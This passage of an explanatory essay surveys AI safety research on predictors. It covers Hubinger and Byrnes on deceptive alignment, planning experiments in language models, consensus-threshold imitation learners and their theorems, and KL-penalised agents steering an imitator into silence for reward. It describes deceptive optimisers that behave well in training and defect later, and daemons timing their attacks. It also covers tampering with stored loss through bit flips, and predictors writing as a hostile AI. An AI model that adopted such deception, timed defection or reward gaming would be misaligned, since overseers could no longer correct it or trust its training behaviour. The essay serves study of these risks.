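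### Predicting well until it no longer matters

An internal optimiser isn't yet a daemon that waits for its moment. Training selects a network by its outputs, so it can't distinguish one whose objective is accuracy from one that predicts accurately for some other reason. Hubinger and colleagues use the name deceptive alignment for the case where an optimiser performs well in training only to keep its objective from being changed. They give three conditions for it:

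1. The optimiser has an objective that extends across updates to its weights.
2. It can work out that training is selecting it for a particular purpose, and roughly what that purpose is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

In one example, a robot on a small grid is trained to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets two training runs and then three runs with its weights frozen. If it heads for B in training, gradient descent changes its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and then switches, it reaches B three times. If its objective covered only the current run, it would go straight to B in training, and gradient descent would change that objective.

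A predictor could easily meet some of these conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts technology shares. Its developers give it data about current AI to improve the forecasts, and the same data lets it learn about its own situation. It could also easily predict that training will end, since developers normally stop at some point.

The lasting objective is much harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues think it is most plausible when the training itself encourages it, for instance because actions in one run have permanent effects on later runs. Training a language model on a fixed collection of text provides no such encouragement, because the model's guess about one document has no effect on what the next document contains.

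If such an objective did appear, training might preserve it. Once the optimiser is predicting as well as it can until it has an opportunity to deviate, its real objective barely affects its outputs, so gradient descent does little to change it. The objective would make predictions worse mainly because looking for those opportunities uses computation that could have gone into prediction, and on a complex task that effect might be small.

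### Is a world model only data?

Byrnes set out the opposing view in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. Self-supervised learning hides part of some data and trains a system to predict the hidden part from the rest. Byrnes argued that a system trained only this way, under certain constraints, wouldn't use its knowledge to plan towards real-world consequences. Gradient descent only changes the network in ways that would have made it more likely to get the last answer right. If the network happened to develop a strategy for influencing future data, later updates would be as likely to remove the strategy as to keep it. Byrnes later added a note that he had become less confident in this part of the piece.

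In the comments, one reader worried that a daemon could arise during the search for models that predict the hidden parts well, because predicting what goal-directed reasoners will do may turn into searching a space that contains such reasoners. Byrnes replied that he was assuming a known, fixed learning algorithm, such as gradient descent on a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and that only the contents would be hard for people to interpret. He pictured those contents as an enormous structure of concepts and the transformations between them, which is passive data and therefore "not a 'daemon' in the usual sense". The designers wrote the program that reads and edits this structure.

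Byrnes didn't deny that a predictor would search, but he pointed out that looking for a word in a document is also a search, and nobody worries about that. The commenter he was answering agreed that search isn't automatically dangerous, but said a deep enough search for, say, a cure for Alzheimer's could turn up solutions nobody wanted.

The passive-data reply works well for an encyclopedia but less well for a Transformer, because a saved program is also passive data until another program runs it. A Transformer's weights determine what it computes each time it makes a prediction, and knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to work out what that computation is. Byrnes seems to recognize this problem in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, written about two years later, where he asks who knows what calculations are happening in layer 100 of a 200-layer network. He is much more optimistic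 about predictors built from explicit variables and the probabilities that connect them, but today's language models are deep networks.

### Where the two sides part

The later essay defends predictors differently. Byrnes now expects them to contain internal optimisers, and thinks this is fine as long as the predictors do only what he calls within-universe processing, where no step of the calculation happens because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Such a system would run in the same way, for the same reasons, in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. It might try several ways of analysing a sentence and choose one by a poor criterion, but the only result would be a bad prediction, which gradient descent would eventually fix. The dangerous kind is "4th-wall-breaking" processing, where the system does something because of what it will cause in the real world.

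His best technical point concerns non-Cartesian daemons, which break the intended protocol. Let f(θ) be the loss that the training program should calculate for weights θ, and F(θ) the number actually stored in memory. Normally they are equal. Suppose that certain weights cause the hardware to flip bits, so that F drops to zero while f stays at 2. Trial and error would favor those weights, because it selects for low F. Backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for gradient descent, follows the intended formula and so gives the slope of f, which the bit flips don't affect. One commenter first objected that the gradient would push towards anything that lowered the loss, but accepted this explanation. Backpropagation therefore removes a reward for tampering, but it doesn't stop a network that already has another reason to tamper.

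A commenter called Evan, evidently Hubinger since Byrnes refers to the 2019 paper as his, replied to the main argument that a deceptive optimiser could have almost any goal. He added that it doesn't need to break the fourth wall in training, because the benefit of deception comes through the ordinary output channel. Byrnes agreed that a deceptive optimiser would score well if one somehow appeared. But he thought gradient descent was unlikely to produce one, because a predictor that starts doing a little planning for real-world effects doesn't predict any better.

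Hubinger replied that he expects deception mainly because a deceptive model may be a simpler solution, which training could find without any pressure towards deception. Byrnes was sceptical that this applies to predictors. He argued that a robot that can't plan in the real world fails at its task, however simple it is, whereas a predictor could score just as well without real-world planning and would have one less thing to encode.

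Byrnes then raised the obvious objection himself. Perhaps a system gets planning automatically, rather than as an extra part, once it can model the world and search over strategies, which a good predictor has to do anyway. Hubinger said this was basically his own objection. Byrnes thought he disagreed but wasn't very certain, and the exchange ended there.

Neither of them had measured how much complexity planning adds. Byrnes said he had only a low-confidence hunch that training would produce nothing but harmless processing, though he was much surer that a system limited to such processing would be safe. He also gave a counterexample to any firm barrier between the two kinds of processing. People who believe they live in a computer simulation sometimes act to influence whoever is running it, even though nothing trained them to do so.

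Another commenter argued that a predictor of arbitrary text has to understand real-world effects anyway, since some texts describe security exploits. Byrnes answered that the predictor could predict what security researchers write while still modelling the universe from outside, without treating its own calculations as part of it. He hopes this outside view will offer protection, whereas Kosoy thinks it helps make a predictor vulnerable to simulators.

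### What experiments have found

Experiments can at least test whether networks trained to predict develop search or planning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that they develop something like gradient descent. As each new item in a sequence arrives, the network would fit a temporary model to the items so far and use it to predict the next one. The paper gives a theoretical construction in which simplified Transformers do this when the loss is squared error. If real networks do the same, they contain internal optimisers whose only objective is to fit the current sequence, which is the kind Byrnes considers harmless.

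The most direct evidence on a base model comes from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). They compared the base version of Google's Gemma-2-2B with a version further trained to follow instructions. Using a tool that splits a network's internal activity into interpretable features, they looked for features that represented a word the model hadn't written yet. They counted such a feature as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changed the next word, made the later word disappear and changed something in between.

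In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. The instruction-tuned model already represented that "1" several symbols earlier, when it was about to write a comma. Suppressing this representation made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

The researchers ran the method on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. The results were clear for 24 of them, with the model planning in 13 and improvising word by word in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The instruction-tuned model solved all 24, but only because the researchers had excluded its failures. When they looked inside the base model, they found that it often planned too, but less well. On one task it was heading towards both a correct formula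 and a wrong one with a minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign led it to the correct answer. They conclude that instruction tuning refines an ability to plan that the base model already has.

This experiment gives some support to Hubinger's side, because planning appeared in a system that had only learned to predict. But the model planned only a few symbols of its own text, and predicting programmers well requires anticipating where a line of code is going. Byrnes doubts the step from this kind of planning to making plans for the outside world, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment also covers only one small model.

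Even in text, models don't always plan. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completed a rhyming couplet without any sign of choosing the rhyme in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested rhyming in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model a first line, such as one ending in "fright", and checked whether they could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They could in the largest model of each family. To test whether the model was using this information, they then replaced that internal state with one from a line ending in a different word, such as "fear".

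Only Gemma-3-27B was using information about its future rhyme to plan. Replacing its state at the best layer switched the rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. In the other 13 models the effect was close to zero, and they kept relying on the rhyme word itself. The estimate rests on five pairs of prompts, and the results don't separate base models from those with further training. They are still a useful warning to anyone looking for daemons that a network can contain information about its future output without using it to plan.

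*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a similar gap in the wider literature. Training a model to predict the next word should, in principle, lead it to plan whole sequences, but studies have mostly reported short-range planning. The paper points to a mismatch between the human text that models learn from and the text they generate.

Longer plans have been found in systems that learned to act. Nainani and colleagues cite a chess network that represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns, and an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that represents the series of moves needed to solve it. Training can therefore build look-ahead into a network's weights through small improvements, at least in some systems. But looking ahead directly helps a system win at chess or solve Sokoban, whereas Byrnes's argument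 is about predictors, which gain nothing from planning to change the world.

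## Can a careful prior and a consensus threshold keep daemons out?

Nobody knows whether training would put a daemon in a large predictor, so researchers have looked for designs that would stay safe even if it did. One approach is to choose a prior that gives malign hypotheses very little weight. Another is a consensus threshold, under which the predictor answers only where its main hypotheses agree. Consensus has stronger mathematical support, but the best theorems cover an idealised imitation learner with an explicit list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right. It is much less clear how to get a similar guarantee for a neural network.

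### Changing the prior

The speed prior, which penalises computing time, is a weak defence on its own because doubling a program's running time adds only one bit to its penalty. In the earlier invented example, the honest hypothesis was 500 bits long and the malign one 250. The speed prior ranks the honest hypothesis higher only if the malign program runs more than 2^250 times as long, a number with 76 digits. If both programs simulate a whole universe, there is no obvious reason to expect such a large difference in running time.

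Designers could also exclude slow programs altogether. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) offers a version in which the hypotheses are programs whose running time grows at most in proportion to the length of the history. This makes the learner computable, which the Solomonoff prior isn't. But it limits only how the running time grows, so a program that spends 10^100 steps on every observation still qualifies unless the designers also cap the steps per observation. Even a strict cap wouldn't answer Kosoy's point that a predictor could reason about simulators without running them.

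Kosoy proposed a different fix in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post on the imitation work. Her fix changes how the prior treats the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that picks out our camera from everything else in the universe. In her proposal, a program drawn from the Solomonoff prior supplies the physics, and a simple machine with randomly chosen internal connections turns the program's output into observations. This machine is usually large, so a bridge rule can be long and arbitrary without losing much prior probability, as long as it is easy to compute.

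In the invented example, 300 of the honest hypothesis's 500 bits specify the bridge rule. If every hypothesis gets a generous allowance for the bridge rule, the simulators lose much of the advantage that made their program shorter. Kosoy notes that her prior differs from the ordinary one only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore. The factor matters here because the simulators' advantage is also a constant factor.

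Christiano had considered a similar idea but found a problem with "giant" universes that perform every possible computation. A lightly penalized bridge rule could then select whichever computation an attacker wanted, and the hypothesis would avoid the penalty for its length. Kosoy answered that this selection carries its own penalty. Picking out a program of n bits takes a particular piece of machinery with around n states, and the chance that a random machine contains it is far below 2^(−n), so writing the program down directly would incur a smaller penalty.

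Christiano still worried that the designers might get something else wrong, such as the choice of programming language or the anthropic update, and that one remaining gap could be enough for an attacker. Kosoy thinks most gaps wouldn't help, because a prior biased towards some type of universe mostly favours simulators from that type of universe, who would probably share the bias and aim at universes like their own. Christiano would rather have a predictor that is as good as its attackers at noticing such things, so that if simulators can work out that certain decisions deserve extra weight, the predictor can too.

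The most direct proposal is Kosoy's "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses completely. She suggests that designers might be able to engineer one using metacosmology, the study of civilisations in other simple universes, but that this could be very difficult in practice. The field doesn't exist yet, and designers would also have to recognise the simulation hypotheses, whose programs contain no explicit plan to deceive anyone. Kosoy adds that knowledge of metacosmology could be hazardous, and that people who had it would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

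Even a successful atheist prior might not keep daemons out. Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent oracle thinking about Bostrom's simulation argument. A short simulation containing only the oracle and its observations would take little compute, so for every important prediction an oracle makes in the real world, there could be millions of simulated ones. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It reaches this conclusion by ordinary argument, without giving any prior weight to programs full of aliens, so removing those programs from the prior wouldn't prevent it.

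### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

A consensus threshold works as long as one good hypothesis keeps enough weight to block the others, even if nobody recognises which hypotheses are malign.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply this idea to an imitation learner that can ask its demonstrator for help at any time. The designers choose a small number α, and at each step the learner does the following:

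1. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight.
2. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it.
4. It uses the leftover probability to query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Only the demonstrator's own choices update the weights. The learner's actions aren't evidence of what the demonstrator would have done.

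Suppose there are three hypotheses, H1 to H3, and two possible actions, A and B.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Weight ÷ combined weight down to this row | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H2 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| H3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α at 0.05, all three hypotheses pass. The lowest probabilities for A and B are both 0.1, so the learner queries with probability 0.8. With α at 0.2, H3 drops out. The lowest probabilities are now 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so the learner queries with probability 0.1.

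If H3 is true, that second setting is unsafe. The demonstrator would choose A only 10% of the time, but the learner chooses it 80% of the time without asking. The rare cases where the learner asks and the demonstrator picks A bring the total to 81%. An ordinary Bayesian mixture, with no threshold, would give A a probability of 79%.

With α at 0.05, the total is 18%, of which 10% comes from the learner itself and 8% from the demonstrator, who is asked 80% of the time and takes the action in a tenth of those cases. This is still more than the demonstrator's 10%, but as long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis, a single step can at most double the demonstrator's probability of taking an action. The learner's own probability can't exceed the demonstrator's, because it is the minimum over a set of values that includes the true one, and asking can add at most the demonstrator's probability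 again. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore stays at zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses, with prior weight w, describes the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. The theorems assume very little about the rest of the world, which can be random and need not repeat itself. Earlier theorems on imitation needed an environment that restarts, as a driving simulator does when it supplies a new car after each crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a software sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart a relationship after a bad email.

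One theorem concerns the danger in the H3 example. The probability that the learner keeps the true hypothesis at every step, forever, is at least

1 − α/w.

Another limits the queries. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step and there are |A| possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

Lowering α raises the guaranteed chance of always keeping the true hypothesis, but it also raises the limit on the sum. If w is 0.1 and there are two actions, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the guaranteed chance from 50% to 99.9% and the limit from about 4 million to about 500 trillion.

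A finite sum of cubes forces the query probability towards zero, but the queries may never stop. A learner that queried with probability 1/√t at step t would have a finite sum of cubes. It would still make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps, and would keep querying at a slowing rate.

The theorem on unlikely events needs one more assumption, fairness. An action must have the same effects whoever chose it, and the demonstrator mustn't behave differently depending on who made the earlier choices. Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator acted the whole time. Let s be the limit on the sum of cubes, and x = t²s/(27p). Then the probability that the event happens under the learner while the true hypothesis stays in the kept set is at most

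t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With w at 0.1, α at 0.05 and two actions, p would need tens of millions of zeros after the decimal point before the limit for a billion steps fell below 1. For short runs, the doubling argument gives a tighter limit. Over 100 steps the probability can grow by a factor of at most 2^100, or about 10^30, so an event with a probability of 10^(−40) under the demonstrator has a probability of at most about 10^(−10) under the learner. Over long runs that factor becomes too large to be useful, and the theorem improves on it by using the fact that queries become rarer.

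The result shows that very unlikely disasters stay unlikely, which is new for a world without restarts, but it doesn't give an engineer a usable safety margin. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge the dependence on w as a weakness. They suggest starting with compulsory queries, which would often raise the weight of the true hypothesis quickly before the learner begins to act. They can't offer general guidance on choosing α, because it should be a few orders of magnitude below w, which the designers don't know.

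### Half a million models of a travel agent

In a small experiment in the same paper, the demonstrator works for a high-end travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. At each step a client may need a restaurant, and if so the demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices about it: whether it has plenty of vegetarian options, has a Michelin star, serves unfamiliar local specialities, and will look good on Instagram. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give 12 unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 531,441 models of the demonstrator.

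A client leaves once some other set of preferences makes the recommendations more than 100 times as likely as the client's own preferences do. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after the first restaurant without one.

The researchers set α to 10^(−14) and ran the learner for 2^15 (32,768) steps with each of 20 random seeds. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever left. Only three steps in eight involve a client, so the learner queried on about 4% of the actual requests.

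In the run the paper describes in detail, the learner was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one client, the model with most of the weight gave a combination of features a probability of 2/9. Another model that had passed the test gave it only 1/9, so the learner used 1/9 and added the difference to its probability of asking.

Real performance was far better than the guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula limits the sum of cubes to around 10^50, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The experiment's conditions were also favorable, because the true model was on the list by construction and none of the other half-million models was waiting for the best moment to deceive.

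### How many queries would daemons cause?

Removing daemons might take many more queries than removing ordinary wrong hypotheses, and Christiano focused on this problem in the 2021 discussion. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them honest, all making definite predictions. If each query rules out about half of those remaining, ten queries are enough to find the honest one. But if each of the 999 others deviates on a different day, the learner needs 999 queries, because each query removes only one. With 2^100 hypotheses, the good case takes 100 queries and the bad case takes more than 10^30.

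Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, but found it preposterous as a description of early learning, when most wrong hypotheses fail quickly and in large groups. Treacherous hypotheses would remain, and he expected the number of queries from then on to depend on their total weight relative to that of the true hypothesis. He thought this ratio would be manageable.

Christiano was much less sure. He wouldn't be surprised if, with models a trillion bits long, the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio 2^100. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to work out both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than the program it generates and runs, as in the exec example.

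However, a high weight on treacherous hypotheses doesn't mean there are many of them. Cohen pointed out that a single treacherous hypothesis with a billion times the true one's weight takes only one query to expose, provided α is small enough to keep the true one. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest model, there must be around 2^100 other treacherous models that are also shorter than the honest one, because anyone can pad a program with useless bits.

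Cohen and Christiano then disagreed about whether daemons would take turns attacking. Cohen thought many would choose the same few important moments, so one query would eliminate a whole group. He argued that spreading the attacks out would help daemons as a class by exhausting the demonstrator, but an individual daemon that attacks early gets caught and gains nothing. Christiano thought competent daemons would avoid crowded moments if the learner was almost certain to query then. He argued that if the demonstrator could answer only a billion questions and there were a billion competent daemons, at least one would get an opportunity about as good as the billionth best.

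Hubinger suggested that the daemons might cooperate by waiting until the true hypothesis had lost its influence and then all deviating together. Cohen answered that they couldn't interact and that any defectors among them would benefit from the others' patience. Another commenter wasn't convinced, because daemons with partly similar goals might be happy for any of them to succeed.

Kosoy proposed a rule that better controls the number of queries. It assumes that designers know an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true one. In a simplified setting with two possible answers, 0 and 1, the predictor adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each answer. It answers only if one side leads by more than ε, and otherwise makes a query. If ε is 0.1 and the totals are 0.7 and 0.3, it can safely give the answer with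 more weight, because that side would still lead after losing 0.1. If the totals are 0.55 and 0.45, it has to make a query because the lead is only 0.1.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question of queries for deterministic demonstrators, but only if ε/δ isn't enormous, and he thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2^100 or more. Kosoy first replied that such a high ratio would mean we are almost certainly in a malign simulation already, and would have bigger problems than AI. She later withdrew this argument because a simulation hypothesis can be especially good at explaining why *the AI* finds itself in a position worth attacking. This also led her to propose the new prior for bridge rules.

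### When the true hypothesis is missing

Koen Holtman, another commenter, described what happens if α is too large. In his example, 10 billion equally weighted policies have agreed on everything so far. If α is 10^(−4), the learner keeps only 10,000 of them, chosen arbitrarily because they are tied, so the chance that the true policy is included is one in a million. All the wrong policies then recommend the same action, which would kill the demonstrator. Because the 10,000 kept policies agree, the learner acts without asking the demonstrator.

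With α at 10^(−11), the learner would have kept all 10 billion policies, and the true policy would have blocked the action. Holtman's case therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, which give no protection when α is larger than w. But it is a problem for Cohen's reply that wrong policies eventually lose their weight. After the demonstrator's death, every query returns no action, so the learner gradually eliminates the policies that predicted one and ends up accurately imitating a demonstrator who does nothing.

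A smaller α doesn't help if the true demonstrator isn't among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. If the best honest hypothesis loses 0.01 bits more per step than a daemon with a slightly better model of the demonstrator, then after 10,000 informative observations it is 100 bits behind. Its weight relative to the daemon's has fallen by a factor of 2^100, so it fails the test for any realistic α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that a good approximation would still keep bad events unlikely, but they leave the proof to other researchers.

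The consensus threshold can't prevent some harms even when the true hypothesis is present. It compares predictions, so it can't stop a non-Cartesian daemon that does damage through the side effects of the computation, as Kosoy noted in the discussion and Cohen accepted. It also doesn't stop self-fulfilling forecasts, because benign hypotheses can agree on them.

### From a list of hypotheses to a neural network

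Hubinger initially objected that Cohen's work assumed the whole problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could well select a treacherous model, and that the algorithm prevents this with some probability. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic, but he and Shah still thought that most of the practical danger was elsewhere.

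Hubinger's remaining worry was that gradient descent finds one network that performs well, not the whole set of plausible ones. If the easiest network to find is deceptive, the existence of an honest one doesn't help, because training doesn't keep track of it. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, and probably more so as they get larger. Networks with the same flaw would agree on the same wrong answer. When Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, raised a similar concern, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

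Using disagreement this way has had some success in smaller systems. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an ensemble of imitators deferred to the demonstrator when its members disagreed enough, which made it more robust. However, the experiment's environment could restart after a failure, and a daemon that deliberately agrees with the other members is harder to detect than an ordinary mistake.

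The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Christiano expects efficient AI systems to run a single hypothesis most of the time, in which case Kosoy's rule could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about ε/δ. Kosoy thinks a good algorithm can consider several plausible hypotheses without running them all in full, since a malign hypothesis must do this itself to work out both the correct prediction and the false one it will give. Christiano replied that a daemon may only need to reason about a short list of possibilities, and that nobody knows how to write down the general algorithm.

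Kosoy also sketched a way to train a network to ask for help. It would learn on large numbers of synthetic environments, where the trainers know the true probability q of each outcome. Asking earns nothing. Predicting probabilities p earns

1 − (1 − δ) × (the largest value, over all outcomes, of (p + ε)/(q + ε)),

where δ and ε are now just small constants in the reward. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, perfectly accurate predictions earn 0.1. Giving a 50% probability to something with a true probability of 1% earns about −22. The network should therefore learn to predict only when it is confident and otherwise ask. Kosoy said that this exact formula was probably not quite right.

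The synthetic data matters because a daemon would learn almost nothing about the real world during training, as in Kosoy's class II systems. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model could behave perfectly until it saw something the trainers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody has yet factored. Kosoy answered that under realizability the real world is another draw from the training distribution, so the network can't distinguish it from training. Hubinger doubted that this assumption would hold for any competitive system, because such a system would need real data, and internet text would be enough to reveal what year it is.

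### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

Developers often use a predictor to restrain an agent. They start with a model that imitates people, train it to earn rewards, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent‖imitator) = the average, over what the agent does, of log(agent's probability / imitator's probability).

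With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do once in 22,026 cases, the divergence is 10 nats, because e^10 is about 22,026. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this penalty as standard for the leading language models of the time and prove that it can fail if the imitator is Bayesian, even when the people it imitates are perfectly trustworthy.

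Keeping an agent close to an imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person being imitated. Suppose a trusted engineer would never disable a certain alarm, but an imitator gives this a 1% chance because its training data didn't include the situation. An agent that also disables the alarm 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineer.

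The 1% is worrying by itself, but an agent can make the problem much worse by looking for unfamiliar situations. We can turn any hypothesis about the engineer into a new one by adding the instruction "once event E has happened, do whatever maximises the agent's reward". If the instruction takes 30 bits, the new hypothesis starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Until E happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

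A hypothesis with a billionth of the weight hardly matters for a predictor on its own, and in the malign-prior argument it is too long to worry about. An agent, however, can wait for E and then make the unlikely behaviour certain. The resulting divergence is at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, and most of it comes at the start. The imitator then takes the strange actions as evidence of how the engineer behaves in the new situation, and assigns high probability to more of them.

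The theorem shows that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a total divergence that depends on the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the agent's goal, the event and one number used in the search for a policy, plus a small constant. Cohen and colleagues consider cases where nearly maximum reward is dangerous, for example because the agent could get it only by seizing control of the reward signal. In those cases, the designers need to limit divergence to less than that total.

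More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet a little more complex to describe, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, a measure based on the difference between probabilities, makes the problem worse. Under that measure, only actions that maximise the reward can become more likely, even if the imitator is perfect.

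### A teacher who says nothing

To look for a similar effect in practice, the researchers used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they describe as nearly state of the art. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate model rewarded the agent with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the sentiment of the student's replies was. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

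The agents learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long silent exchange reliably earns reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish the pattern, after which staying silent used very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. Ten nats were too few for the change of spacing, and with that budget the teacher was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

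Probably fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably more than 10 nats away from the people in the training data, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model imitating them. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose Mixtral's original teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

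The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and silence would be a simple behaviour even if it weren't the best way to earn this reward. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. But they found that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour for only a small penalty, and the proof depends on this step. The problem was as bad or worse in conversations with more turns, even though the same total budget had to cover more text.

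A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. A summary of this conversation would presumably mention that the teacher never spoke, which the penalty could then catch. The commenter noted that the idea would need testing.

### Using the cautious imitator instead

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to replace the Bayesian imitator with the consensus version. The proof takes one line. If the true demonstrator is among the kept hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

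KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

Any agent that stays within its limit for the cautious imitator therefore also stays within it for the demonstrator. In the alarm example, the engineer's true probability of disabling the alarm is zero, so the minimum is zero and the agent can't disable it under any finite limit. The agent may sometimes have no acceptable action left and have to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far the agent surpasses humans.

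They had no practical version to test. How to approximate the cautious imitator with a reasonable amount of computing was still an open question, and they knew of no leading language model trained this way. They thought an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but if a catastrophe was possible, they wouldn't endorse one without a strong argument that it covered all the relevant hypotheses. Hubinger raised the same problem about networks that share their mistakes.

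More recent work tries to make agents cautious through the rewards they consider possible instead. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study a Bayesian agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose hypotheses allow for a large negative reward, −L. Once the agent has consistently earned high rewards, it becomes reluctant to try novel schemes. For example, suppose it earns 0.9 per step and finds a scheme that would probably earn 1. If L is 10,000 and the agent assigns that loss a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is 10, far more than the possible gain of 0.1 on that step. This could discourage an agent from exploiting unfamiliar situations, but a daemon inside a predictor has its own goals and may not care about the rewards its host expects.

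## What if the predictor is asked about a dangerous agent or future?

In Kosoy's attack from counterfactuals, the predictor is accurate and contains no daemon, but the correct answer to someone's question is whatever a hostile AI would write. A careful prior and a consensus threshold don't help, because they only protect accuracy. If a hostile AI is the most likely author of a document, all the good hypotheses will agree on that.

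### Who would have written this?

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors examine the problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They assume a predictor with no goals of its own and want to use it for difficult work such as AI safety research. The user describes a document, and the predictor fills in the most likely contents. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote an article explaining that no single solution exists, as a real article with that title probably would. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the text claimed to present a full solution.

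Users can get more ambitious work from a predictor by describing a document that only a more capable author could have written, but that author may be an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same shift could happen with research papers. Asking about later years makes an AI author more likely, because the future probably contains more AIs, and more powerful ones.

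Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to human researchers publishing a full solution to alignment within a year. It also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a deceptive AI publishing a fake solution to manipulate whoever reads it. If someone asks the predictor for a document containing a full solution, it is about 100 times as likely to return the fake as a real one.

A predictor could imitate a hostile AI without having seen one in its training data, as long as it can work out that one might exist. It doesn't need to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and his co-authors compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should take. They then assume that reading such an output is always fatal. This is sensible for planning but goes further than the comparison supports, because a weak predictor's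 imitation of a brilliant manipulator might not be very persuasive.

They also found a small hint of the problem in GPT-3.5. It wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they instead asked for the author right after the title, it answered "Sophia", so the text it had written may have made an AI author seem more likely. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Sophia is also the name of a famous humanoid robot. They caution that this version of GPT-3.5 had further training as an assistant, which might have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

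### Asking about a safer world

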